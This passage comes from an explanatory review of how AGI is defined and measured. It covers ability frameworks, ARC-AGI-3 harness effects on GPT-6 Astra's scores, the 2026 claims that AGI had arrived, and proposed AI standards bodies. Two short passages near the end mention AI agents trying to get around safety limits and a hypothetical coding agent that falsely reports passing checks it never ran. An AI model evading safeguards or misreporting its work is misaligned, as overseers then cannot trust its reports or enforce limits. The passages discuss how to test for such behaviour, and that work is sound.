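The protocol has three stages. Testers first give the system a broad set of private tasks in varied formats, and an independent party audits the tasks and the results. They then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. Finally, they calculate what percentage of these people the system beats on each faculty. A bar chart of the results would show System A with nine tall bars and a gap, which would clearly distinguish it from System B.

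Comparing a system with a human sample makes its scores easier to interpret, but their meaning depends on who is in the sample. The 2023 levels compared a system with people who have the relevant skill, while the 2026 framework compares it with adults in general. A system that drafts contracts better than 70% of adults might be worse than nearly every lawyer.

Burnell and colleagues also say that a system scoring above the human median on all ten faculties would match at least half of the sample. This is true of each faculty separately but not of all ten together. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all ten, and the system might beat only one person in 1,024 on every faculty. Human abilities tend to go together, so the real figure would be higher, but most people would still fall short, since half are below the median on the first faculty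 alone. A profile compares the system with a different set of people on each faculty, so "above the median everywhere" is a much more demanding standard than "as capable as an average adult".

The two groups also differ on tools. Suppose a chatbot saves notes about its users in a database and looks them up the next day. Hendrycks and colleagues treat such lookups as a workaround that hides the lack of a real long-term memory. Burnell and colleagues test the whole system, including its built-in tools, and measure only how well it keeps track of information over time. The same product could therefore score badly on memory in one framework and well in the other. Burnell and colleagues admit that their approach has odd results. A model appears to become more intelligent when someone adds a better tool, and a history test ends up measuring search skill if the system can go online.

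Much of the framework still lacked good tests. The day after the paper's date, Burnell and colleagues announced a competition on Kaggle, a website for data science contests, to create tests for the five faculties with the largest gaps: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Entrants had a month and could win a share of $200,000, with results due on 1 June 2026.

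A public competition can quickly produce many candidate tests, and entrants could try theirs on leading models straight away. But a competition can't show that a test of attention measures attention. To establish that, researchers need to check whether the test's results agree with those of other attention tests and predict anything outside the test. By the framework's own account, nobody has yet done the empirical work to connect each faculty with performance on real tasks.

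### Abilities that go together in people

Psychologists trust a short memory test because people who do well on it usually do well at other things that need memory. The CHC theory consists largely of such patterns in people, and they may not hold for a machine built and trained in a completely different way. Morris and colleagues warned in 2023 that researchers would have to check whether psychological tests suit computers before using the tests in an AGI benchmark.

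GPT-5's scores already give some evidence that abilities combine differently in language models than in people. An adult with full marks in mathematics and no ability to form new memories would be a rare neurological case, but this profile was normal for language models in 2025.

In people, scores on different mental tests nearly always rise together, and one general factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the differences in scores. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, looked for a similar factor in the results of 39 language models on 14 benchmarks. For the 19 models with complete results on five of the benchmarks, a single factor accounted for 90% of the differences. This seems to show that models have even more general intelligence, in the statistical sense, than people do.

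But Krakauer points out that newer models are better than older ones at almost everything, that they learn from similar data, and that their developers aim at the same benchmarks. A researcher who tested children aged four to sixteen would find a similarly strong link between vocabulary and shoe size, because older children know more words and have bigger feet.

He therefore also looked at shorter periods, using four benchmarks:

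| Period | Models | Share of the first factor |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 64% |

The fall in the last row coincides with the arrival of models that reason at length before answering, and Krakauer suggests that abilities may have begun to grow less correlated. He calls the result provisional, but even that may overstate the evidence, because with only four models and four benchmarks, purely random scores would produce a first factor explaining roughly 60% of the variance. The data cannot settle whether the abilities of recent models are correlated.

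Hendrycks and colleagues have a partial defence because they score each ability separately. They don't have to assume that a machine with a good vocabulary also has a good memory, and their total score would make sense even if the ten abilities were unrelated in machines.

The objection is stronger against the list itself. Factor analysis detects abilities in which people differ. Nearly every adult knows that a cup still exists after someone shuts it in a cupboard, so a test of this would show almost no differences between adults and would produce no factor. A machine could lack an ability like this, which intelligence tests have no reason to include because nearly everyone has it. Hendrycks and colleagues test some of these abilities with questions about common sense and videos of physically impossible events. The DeepMind list also draws on experiments, brain scans and studies of patients,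 but neither group can be sure that its list is complete.

It is also uncertain whether the test for each ability measures what it is supposed to measure. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, gives the example of a system that does well on legal questions. One evaluator might conclude that it is good at legal reasoning, and another that it is good at answering questions about a supplied text. Both descriptions fit every question on the test, but the evaluators would expect different results if a lawyer asked for a memo that required finding current cases. More questions of the original kind would not show who was right. Some companies advertised that the way they had built their legal research tools kept them free of invented facts, but a later evaluation found invented facts in more than 17% of queries.

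*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) proposes validating tests with a nomological network, which is a set of predictions about how an ability relates to other abilities, to tasks and to outcomes outside the test. For example, if a test really measures memory storage, an assistant with a high score should need fewer reminders during a month-long project than one with a low score, and its speed score should make less difference. Researchers can check such predictions one by one without a finished theory of intelligence, but the work is demanding, and nobody has done it for all ten abilities on either list.

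### Defining AGI by its architecture

Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025), in *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, think that better tests would not be enough. They are replying to a Nature article by Chen and colleagues, who argue that language models already have general intelligence because they have passed a series of increasingly hard tests. They object that such a series "inherits the validity of the tests from which it is assembled". The same applies to a sum of ten scores, because if the memory tests measure something other than memory, adding the other nine scores doesn't correct the error.

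They also argue that performance depends on both capacity and exposure. No one thinks an adult is stupid for knowing nothing about a subject she has never come across. A model may fail a test because it can't reason or because its training data didn't cover the topic, and it may pass because the answers were in the data. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is correct because companies don't publish the data.

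Hendrycks and colleagues recommend rewording questions, or using new ones on the same topic, to see whether the score drops. This catches a model that has memorised particular answers, but not one trained on far more questions of a given type than any person could practise. The argument that training inflates scores is strongest for the tests of knowledge and mathematics. It is much weaker for a question about yesterday's conversation, because no training data could contain the answer.

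Subasioglu and Subasioglu propose defining AGI by how a system works. They list five conditions: a single representation that combines the senses and is grounded in a body, built-in directives that guide the system, knowledge structures that it can revise without retraining, many closely connected expert modules, and a layer that coordinates them. A system's level, from one to five, depends on how it meets these conditions. They expect a sixth component, interconnectedness, to emerge from the others, but offer no independent way to measure it.

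This avoids the problem of exposure, since an inspector would examine the machine's organisation rather than its answers. But the definition now depends on a theory of mechanism, and the developers of ACT-R, Soar and Sigma still disagree about that foundation after decades of work. Subasioglu and Subasioglu report no working system and leave open whether meeting all five conditions would be enough. The definition would also exclude a machine that could do everything an educated adult can do but lacked a body. An inspector would need access to the system's internals, as a tester of FIPA's "inform" messages did, and companies often keep these secret. And as Subasioglu and Subasioglu point out, a system that thinks in a human-like way may still perform far below human level, so anyone who wanted to know whether it could do a job would have to test it.

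## The September 2026 claims that AGI had arrived

In September 2026 two technology executives announced that AGI had arrived. Neither used the 2023 levels, the ten-ability score or any other published measure.

OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era". According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. When a reporter asked whether this was a formal announcement, Brockman replied that the term no longer had anything to do with OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft and was now more of a guiding idea for the company's mission, according to *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), from the Chinese business site Huxiu. The agreement had once contained a clause that AGI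 would trigger, but a fixed term had since replaced it, so the two companies no longer relied on a threshold that nobody knew how to check.

Three days later Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". The Next Web (2026) points out that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, and that Huang was replying to the head of the company that built OpenAI's data centre in Texas. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* (Kahn, 2026) covered his first such announcement of the year, in March. According to TechSpot, Huang had cited the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw for that claim. The two announcements give different dates for AGI's arrival, and nobody can show which is wrong because Huang didn't define AGI.

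A financial interest in a claim is a good reason to want someone else to check it, even though it doesn't make the claim false. No public authority checked the claims that AGI had arrived. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, reports that the US government's review of new models is voluntary and does not clear them for release, and that Europe has no check before release.

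The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry, replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". But critics can also choose their standards freely. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, a commentary from the consultancy Forrester, accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts. He had helped to write the ten-ability definition, but he answered Huang with a different test, a list of ten difficult tasks from a bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. Marcus had published the list well before Astra appeared, so he did not invent it to exclude the model, but he had still given two different standards for what he would accept as AGI.

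### Astra and the older tests

The AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on AGI, replied on 10 September with *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). It notes that neither executive had named a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence, then compares Astra with the tests that researchers have proposed over the decades.

For two of the oldest tests, the Society lists only evidence from earlier GPT models and none from Astra itself. They are Turing's imitation game, in which a machine has to converse like a human, and the Lovelace Test, in which it has to create something that its designers can't explain by how they designed it. Bello and Bringsjord, who also demanded proof that cognitive architectures converge, proposed the Lovelace Test with one co-author. The Society adds that nobody has directly evaluated Astra on several other proposed dimensions of general intelligence.

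Astra does have results on many recent benchmarks, including these:

| Benchmark | What a system has to do | Astra's score |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solve research-level mathematics problems | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Carry out tasks on a computer | 72.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Work through a command line | 57.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Answer expert questions in many subjects | 57.2% |
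| ARC-AGI-3 | Learn unfamiliar games without instructions | 62.7% or 99.9% |

These results are hard to sort into passes and failures because most benchmarks have no pass mark for AGI. Astra would pass OSWorld if a committee set the mark at 70% but fail if it chose 75%. The list by Marcus and Brundage is an exception, because they specified that completing at least eight of the ten tasks would be strong evidence of generality.

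A claim also has to name the system it is about. Within days of the announcements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. An internal model more capable than Astra had produced the proof, and OpenAI had then used Astra to formalise and verify it. The Society argues that abilities spread across several systems cannot all be credited to Astra.

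OpenAI defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work, but it reported no score for Astra on GDPval, its own benchmark of tasks from real occupations (EconoTimes, 2026). That score would have been the most relevant result for OpenAI's definition. Whether Astra can do such work also depends on how reliable it has to be. Huxiu reports that Astra can work alone for about 12 hours at a 50% success rate but only about 70 minutes at 80%. An employer and a researcher could therefore accept the same measurements and disagree about whether Astra can do a day's work.

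### Learning a game without instructions

OpenAI publicised the 99.9% score on ARC-AGI-3. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), which is behind this benchmark, has its own definition of AGI. In *ARC-AGI-3*, it counts a system as an AGI if the system can learn everything that people can learn, with no more experience than they need.

The benchmark consists of 135 games. According to *Schema* (2026), anyone can play 25 of them, and ARC Prize keeps the rest for its own evaluations and competitions. Each game appears on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. A player can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell, but gets no instructions, not even about how to win. A game has at least six levels, and the later ones combine what the player learned earlier. The designers leave out words, numbers and familiar pictures so that general knowledge doesn't help.

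Suppose a game starts with a white square, a grey wall and two dots. A player presses some keys and finds that they move the square. Touching the first dot opens a gap in the wall, and reaching the second dot ends the level. A typical person might need 30 actions to finish, including those used to work out the rules.

ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public. For each level, it took the median number of actions among the people who completed it as the human baseline, h. If a system needs a actions, and a is at least as large as h, its score for the level is

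(h / a)²

With a baseline of 30 actions, a system that needs 40 scores 56%, and one that needs 60 scores 25%. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) also points out that this penalty is steep. Later levels count for more in the total score. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a system can compute for any length of time between them without losing points.

People who failed a level don't affect its median, so the "human baseline" is higher than the performance of an average person. Using ARC Prize's records, OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48%. OpenAI benefits from a low figure, but one would expect the average tester to score below a baseline calculated this way.

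### One model, two scores

A test harness is the software and rules that connect a model to a benchmark, including what the model may remember between steps. ARC Prize ran Astra with two of them. With the standard harness, the model can carry forward notes that it chooses to keep, but not its private reasoning. The other, the provider adapter, preserves that reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can keep using its earlier work.

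Bigio and Sanders had already described this effect in July, in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). They tested an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record of the game exceeded 175,000 characters. Bigio and Sanders kept the reasoning and condensed the oldest messages instead of dropping them. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

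Memory matters so much partly because of the scoring formula. In the game with the two dots, a model that has not retained what the first dot does may test it again. Those repeated moves count as actions, and the formula squares the penalty for them.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores for each setting of Astra's reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it acts:

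| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra's two famous scores differ in reasoning effort as well as harness, with 62.7% at maximum effort without the adapter and 99.9% at high effort with it. When both harnesses ran at high effort, the gap was 45 points. With the adapter, the amount of reasoning made hardly any difference. Even with reasoning effort set to "none", the adapter raised the score from 35.2% to 96.7%, which suggests that preserved reasoning is only part of the explanation and that the handling of long conversations also matters. The full run with the better score also cost less, about $19,000 instead of $26,000.

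The 99.9% score needed both the harness and a much better model. GPT-5.6 Sol had very similar help in July and reached only 38.3%, although on a different set of games. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* therefore overstates the harness's role.

Both organisations have good reasons for their preferred set-up. OpenAI argues that its models learn to work with preserved reasoning and that its products use it, so a test without it measures something customers never see. ARC Prize wants every company's model to face the same minimal interface, and thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. The human testers remembered what they had been thinking a minute earlier, so the adapter is arguably fairer for comparing Astra with people, while the standard harness is fairer for comparing it with other companies' models. However, ARC Prize can't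 read the reasoning that the adapter preserves, which is a drawback for independent testing.

Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, later scored 100%, but only with a provider adapter. In the benchmark's own competition, the winning team, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56%. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* reports that competition entries had to run offline on a single graphics chip within nine hours, so the two scores don't show which system is better at the games.

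### What the test settled

ARC Prize had specified in advance that beating ARC-AGI-3 meant matching or exceeding human action efficiency, on average, in private games that the system was seeing for the first time. By that measure, Astra surpassed people when run with the adapter and maximum effort. It used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

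The procedure also exposed two mistakes by its designers. They had expected action efficiency to keep separating machines from people, because even a machine that solved a game would have to explore more, but Astra's results contradicted this. They also had not said which harness counted, and Astra beat the test with one but not with the other. ARC Prize now publishes both scores, clearly labeled. As with the faulty scoring program in speech recognition, people could find the gap in the rules because everyone was using the same rules.

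None of this required agreement on what AGI is, but it also doesn't show whether Astra is an AGI. When ARC Prize launched the benchmark, it warned that a perfect score would not be "proof of achieving AGI", and it repeated the warning in September. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the result impressive but made the same objection. He thought the main unknown was how robust Astra's abilities would be outside the test. Others have doubted the whole series. The computer scientist Ben Recht said of the first version that "there's nothing about ARC that's general" (Science News, *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*).

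There are also more specific doubts about construct validity. One is that models may score well because of practice. ARC Prize believes that leading models had seen so many puzzles like those in ARC-AGI-1 and 2 that they needed less adaptation to solve new ones. It noticed, for example, that Google's Gemini 3 used the benchmark's standard code for colours without having been told it. ARC-AGI-3 consists of new games, but developers can now practise on the public ones and invent others like them. Another doubt is that the designers meant the games to test reasoning and not perception, but *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues that a system's success depends mainly on perceiving the grid well, and much less on planning. If so, part of any rise in scores may come from better perception.

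### AGI as a contested concept

The foundations-first argument usually assumes that a definition will come eventually. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) doubt this in *Unsocial Intelligence*. They argue that intelligence is what philosophers call a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates. Health is also a thick concept, because a doctor who calls a patient healthy is describing the patient's body and also judging that this is a good way for a body to be. Similarly, people who call a machine intelligent are partly saying which abilities they think are worth having.

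On this view, every definition of AGI favours some values over others. OpenAI's definition counts economically valuable work, so it gives less importance to what people do without pay. Morris and colleagues left physical tasks out of their levels of AGI, but Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's coffee test requires a machine to walk into an ordinary American home and make coffee. Blili-Hamelin and his co-authors accept such choices but object when people present them as purely technical, because then the public has no say in them.

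The reactions to Astra fit this account quite well. Musser asked three researchers in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks AGI arrived years ago, when language models began doing things that nobody had trained them to do. Joscha Bach thinks a truly intelligent system would learn from much less data than today's models. Ben Goertzel finds that Astra only does faster what he could do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark. Agüera y Arcas cares about breadth, Bach about efficient learning and Goertzel about creativity, so they could agree on every fact about Astra and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

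This also undermines the argument in Huxiu's article that a real arrival of AGI would end the dispute, and that the dispute therefore shows AGI has not arrived. If AGI is a contested concept, people will keep disagreeing however capable the machines become.

In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) develop the practical side of the criticism, warning of an "illusion of consensus" in which people think they share a goal because they share a term. They compare AGI with privacy, a concept whose meaning people must keep debating as technology changes. They recommend that researchers pursue several specific goals instead of AGI, and they are sceptical even of ARC's benchmarks, because a famous test encourages companies to chase the top score.

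Supporters of provisional standards can reply that adopting a standard just to compare systems doesn't require believing that it captures what intelligence really is. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart call this reply deflationary and argue that its supporters don't keep to it. Morris and colleagues, for instance, first asked for a common language that would be easy to apply, but then wanted the tests to include things that people value beyond money, even if these are harder to measure.

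That is a fair criticism of how the levels were presented, but it doesn't show that such standards are useless. Governments have set official poverty lines for decades, although people disagree, partly on moral grounds, about what poverty is. A poverty line is useful because everyone can see where it is, calculate who falls below it and argue for moving it. It does harm if officials forget that it is a convention and treat a family one dollar above it as comfortable. An agreed line for AGI could work the same way. Deciding who would draw it is harder, because voters can replace a government that sets a poverty line, while the best-known definitions of AGI come from companies that want to reach it.

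### Judging a claim under several definitions

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, by the business researcher J. E. Aguilera Briones, accepts that people will not agree on a definition. He proposes instead to standardise how they judge a claim. His framework is for people who must decide whether a definition is fit for public use, such as regulators or the parties to a contract.

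The user starts by sorting definitions according to what they count as an achievement. Aguilera Briones finds five families, plus a sceptical position that refuses to count anything as AGI. The user then takes a leading example from each family and rates it low, partial or high on five questions, with a written reason for each rating:

| Criterion | Question about the definition |
|---|---|
| Operationalizability | Could competent people agree on whether a system meets it? |
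| Generality | Does it require breadth that the claimant can't adjust after seeing the results? |
| Autonomy | Does it specify whether the system has to set its own goals? |
| Reference standard | Better than which people, at what? |
| Stability | Will the same rule mean the same thing in later years? |

A separate audit records who wrote the definition, who gains if a system meets it, who certifies the result, whether outsiders can verify or appeal it, and who may change the rule. The framework never adds the ratings into a total, because a single number would hide disagreements that the user needs to see. A total could also let a definition's high technical ratings offset the fact that the company it benefits also certifies the results.

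One popular definition of AGI is a system that performs better than humans on cognitive tasks. Aguilera Briones rates it partial on operationalizability, because anyone can measure the results once the tasks are chosen, but the definition doesn't specify which tasks to use. It rates low on generality, because whoever claims to have AGI can pick tasks that suit their system, and low on autonomy, which it doesn't mention. It also rates low on its reference standard, since "humans" could mean average adults, experts or everyone. The definition in OpenAI's charter does somewhat better, with a partial rating on all five criteria. For example, it compares machines with human workers but doesn't specify which occupations count, how much supervision is allowed or how much the work may cost.

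He then tries the framework on a sample claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. He based his verdicts on evidence from 2024 and 2025, before Astra. The right-hand column below extends the exercise to Astra with the evidence already described:

| Family of definitions | Verdict on the sample claim | Evidence about Astra |
|---|---|---|
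| Better performance than humans | Certified | High scores on many benchmarks |
| Economic substitution | Undecided, no evidence on replacing workers | No GDPval score from OpenAI |
| Levels of capability | Not certified | No agreed test for the levels |
| Psychological abilities | Not certified | No official ten-ability score |
| Efficient learning of new skills | Not certified | 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 |
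| Sceptical position | Refuses to give a verdict | Unlikely to change the answer |

The claim holds only under the definition with the weakest requirements. Aguilera Briones explains that it sounds stronger than it is because it combines an easy test with a demanding phrase. The phrase, "well-educated adult", comes from the ten-ability definition, but the test requires success only on "many" tasks, which the claimant can choose.

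The row on efficient learning has changed most since his evidence. The best entry in the 2025 ARC competition solved 24% of its private puzzles, and a year later Astra surpassed the human baseline on a newer test. A user of the framework could now reasonably mark that row "undecided". ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, and the test's 135 games are a small sample of those skills.

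The framework would stop at its first step with Brockman's and Huang's claims, because neither man gave a definition to rate. The audit could still record that OpenAI wrote the charter's definition, would gain prestige if people accepted that Astra meets it, and had its own president make the judgement. These facts show what an outsider would have to supply before anyone else could rely on Brockman's claim, though they don't show that he was wrong.

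The framework also has values built into it, as Aguilera Briones admits. He designed it for public verdicts that have consequences, so it penalises vagueness. Someone who wanted an early warning of dangerous systems might prefer a looser definition, even if it sometimes gave false alarms. He also warns that moving the power to define AGI from a foreign company to a national ministry would not help if nobody could challenge the ministry.

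More seriously, nobody has shown that the framework gives consistent results. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions, sorted them into families, rated them and picked the sample claim himself. He calls the work a demonstration and says it still needs independent users, cases chosen by other people and a check on whether separate raters agree. Raters may well disagree. One could call OpenAI's definition "partial" on operationalizability because economists can measure work, while another could call it "low" because nobody has measured most of the economy's work at once. The speech recognition teams could settle such differences by running the same scoring program, but a third person comparing these ratings would have only the written reasons to judge by.

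Even if raters agreed, the framework would give six answers, one for each definition, and some decisions need a single answer. A contract that gives a company new rights when it builds an AGI cannot take effect under one definition and not under the other five. The parties would have to choose a definition before signing, and they could at least use the framework to check whether that definition let the company pick its own tasks.

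## What standards bodies and AI companies propose to standardise

A committee can write a safety test without defining AGI, although the parties to a contract about AGI have to choose a definition. The committee can test for specific abilities or risks instead, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. Most official projects on subjects close to AGI do this, as do most of the rules that AI companies proposed in 2026. However, many of the tests needed to measure these abilities are not ready.

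### From proposal to standard

A formal standard begins with a proposal that sets out its subject and scope. At IEEE, a standards board decides whether to authorise the project. A working group then writes a draft, and a balloting group votes on it. IEEE retires an approved standard after ten years if nobody has revised it, and a balloting group can vote to retire it sooner.

ISO and the IEC follow similar steps through a joint AI committee, SC 42, in which national standards bodies take part. At a meeting in Berlin in April 2023, SC 42 agreed to hold a ballot on starting a taxonomy of AI methods and capabilities (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024). The project joined the committee's work programme that August, and 16 months later it was still at that first stage. Reaching consensus takes time, partly because people who disagree with a draft get the chance to change it.

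### Official projects on abilities and terms

IEEE has two projects on measuring what AI can do. One is P3514, *Recommended Practice for Levels of Artificial Intelligence Capabilities for AI Entities*, which it approved as a project in September 2024. The working group plans to define levels of capability and specify the benchmarks that determine a system's level. The benchmarks will depend on where people use the system, for instance on a personal computer, a mobile phone or in a robot.

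Google DeepMind's levels of AGI rate how general a system is, but these levels don't have to. A phone assistant that translates menus and edits photos perfectly might reach the highest level for phones, even though it couldn't do an accountant's job. The working group can therefore finish the levels without agreeing on what AGI is. But buyers may wrongly assume that a phone and a robot with the same level are equally capable.

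IEEE's *Standard for Defining and Measuring the Capabilities of AI Foundation Models*, or P3426, is closer to a general test. Foundation models are large models that developers can adapt to many uses. The project, approved in December 2023, covers the models' perception, thinking and learning, and is inspired by how psychologists define and measure IQ.

An IQ score shows where a person stands in relation to other people. Psychologists give a test to a large sample and convert each person's score with a formula like this:

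IQ = 100 + 15 × (score − average) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely the scores in the sample are spread. If the average is 60 correct answers and the standard deviation is 10, someone with 80 correct answers has an IQ of 130.

If IEEE used this formula for AI, it would have to decide whom to put in the sample. Suppose it used one year's leading models, and they averaged 60 correct answers. A model with 80 correct answers would score 130. If the next year's models averaged 85 with the same spread, the older model's score would drop to 92.5 even though the model had not changed. A sample of people would be more stable, but the working group would have to show that tests designed for people measure the same abilities in machines. The project's published scope leaves open whether the final standard will include a single score like this.

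Both projects were still active in July 2026, so neither had produced an approved standard. By then P3426 had been open for 31 months, and in that time OpenAI had gone from GPT-4 to GPT-5.6.

ISO/IEC 22989, the terminology standard from 2022, comes closest to an official definition of AGI. It describes general AI as systems that handle a broad range of tasks satisfactorily, in contrast to narrow AI, which handles defined tasks for a specific problem. A note adds that people often use the term AGI in a stronger sense, for systems that can do every task a person can. Many chatbots arguably meet the weaker description, but nobody has shown that any system meets the stronger one. The standard sets no threshold for "broad" or "satisfactory", so people could not use it to decide whether Astra is an AGI, though it can help them notice when they are using the term in different senses.

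The taxonomy that SC 42 began in 2023 has a similar purpose. According to ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Taxonomy of AI system methods and capabilities*, it will help people describe an AI system in terms that others understand. A taxonomy can include "planning" as a capability without a theory of how planning works or a test of how well a system plans.

No official body appears to be developing a reference model of AGI. The closest project in SC 42's meeting record is a reference architecture for knowledge engineering, which means building systems that store and use expert knowledge. *What Is the AI Singularity?*, a blog post by ANSI, the American organisation that runs SC 42's secretariat, recommends general standards on terminology, risk and management. Research groups are still the ones developing reference models of whole minds, such as the Common Model,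 and they still disagree about the parts.

### How NIST judges readiness

In its 2024 plan, NIST ranked topics for AI standards in three groups. It considered how mature the science is, whether people widely recognise the need for a standard, whether international involvement would improve the standard, and whether having it soon would make it much more useful.

| NIST's category | Topics |
|---|---|
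| Urgently needed and ready | Terminology; testing methods and measures; the origins of digital content; risk management; security and privacy; sharing information about systems and data; training data; responding to incidents |
| Needed, but requiring more scientific work or maturity | Energy and other resources that models use; checking conformance with other standards; test datasets |
| Needed, but requiring significant foundational work | Explaining AI decisions; arranging how people and AI work together; comparing the performance of AI hardware |

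A topic could enter the top group even if only part of it was ready. Within testing, for example, NIST thought red-teaming, tests of how AI affects people in realistic settings, and the best ways to test for safety risks might need further study. These are some of the tests that a safety standard for very capable AI would need most.

NIST warned that a standard written ahead of the science "may prove unhelpful, counterproductive, or even technically incoherent". But it considered standards for managing risk especially important while measurements were lacking. A company can follow a rule to record known dangers, name someone responsible for each and review them before release, even if nobody can yet measure the dangers precisely. An auditor can check that the company did this, but not whether it judged the dangers correctly.

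A NIST (2026) report on the impact of AI standards repeats several of the urgent topics. The main development since the plan is a pilot project called Zero Drafts, which began in March 2025. Dunietz's *AI Standards Zero Drafts* describes the project as preparatory work for formal standards. Starting from a preliminary text should save a committee time, and NIST also wants to involve people who don't normally take part in standards work. NIST chose two first topics that don't require a definition of AGI: testing, and the documentation of models and datasets. It has published a detailed outline for the testing draft.

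### The call for a standards body

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US standards body for the most capable AI models on 14 July 2026 (the date is from a Chinese financial news report, 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局*, 2026). His *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the brain, and he thinks it is probably only a few years away. The body would choose a set of benchmarks, and a model that reached certain scores on them would count as "Frontier-class". None of the rules he proposes depends on his definition of AGI.

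Hassabis modelled the body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which US brokers pay for and the federal government oversees. Developers would at first volunteer their frontier models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, frontier models would have to pass them before release in the US. The tests would cover dangers such as cyberattacks and biological threats, as well as signs of deception and attempts by AI agents to get around safety limits. The body would replace outdated tests, perhaps every three months at first. It would eventually write its own secret tests so that developers could not train their models to pass them.

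Some of these tests are much easier to define than others. To test for hacking ability, testers can give a model a copy of a computer network with known weaknesses and see whether it breaks in. A test for deception is harder to define, for the same reason that FIPA's "inform" message was. If a coding agent reports that its program passed every check without having run any, it may have tried to mislead the user or misread its own records. Testers could usefully count false reports regardless of the cause, but the count would not distinguish a deceptive agent from a careless one.

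Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares Hassabis's plan with those of Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Amodei wanted a federal agency, like the one that regulates aviation, with the power to block a model from the start. Altman wanted the US to lead an international forum, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would certify companies and countries. All three plans concentrated on the small group of models powerful enough to pose catastrophic or strategic risks, so they needed a way to identify these models but not a way to identify AGI.

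### A standards body without the government

By September, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were discussing a joint standards body. The talks began before Amodei publicly called for companies to coordinate their testing and auditing, according to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*. OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies planned to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by early 2027. Its provisional name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

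The fullest public account of the plan is 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, published on the Chinese site Wallstreetcn, which summarises reporting by The Information. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first tried to create a framework with the US government, and the White House drafted an executive order for a public-private regulator. That effort stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia opposed it. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government became further involved.

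SAFA would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, and set qualifications for independent auditors. It would also turn the companies' earlier voluntary promises into specific practices. For instance, if a company had promised to test its models "thoroughly", SAFA might specify which tests to run, how long before release to run them, and who should see the results.

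NIST's 2024 ranking puts these tasks at different stages of readiness. Incident reporting is close to a topic in the top group, while some kinds of safety testing still needed research. Auditor qualifications are part of conformance checking, which is in the middle group. SAFA could therefore start collecting incident reports well before its auditors could certify that a model is safe.

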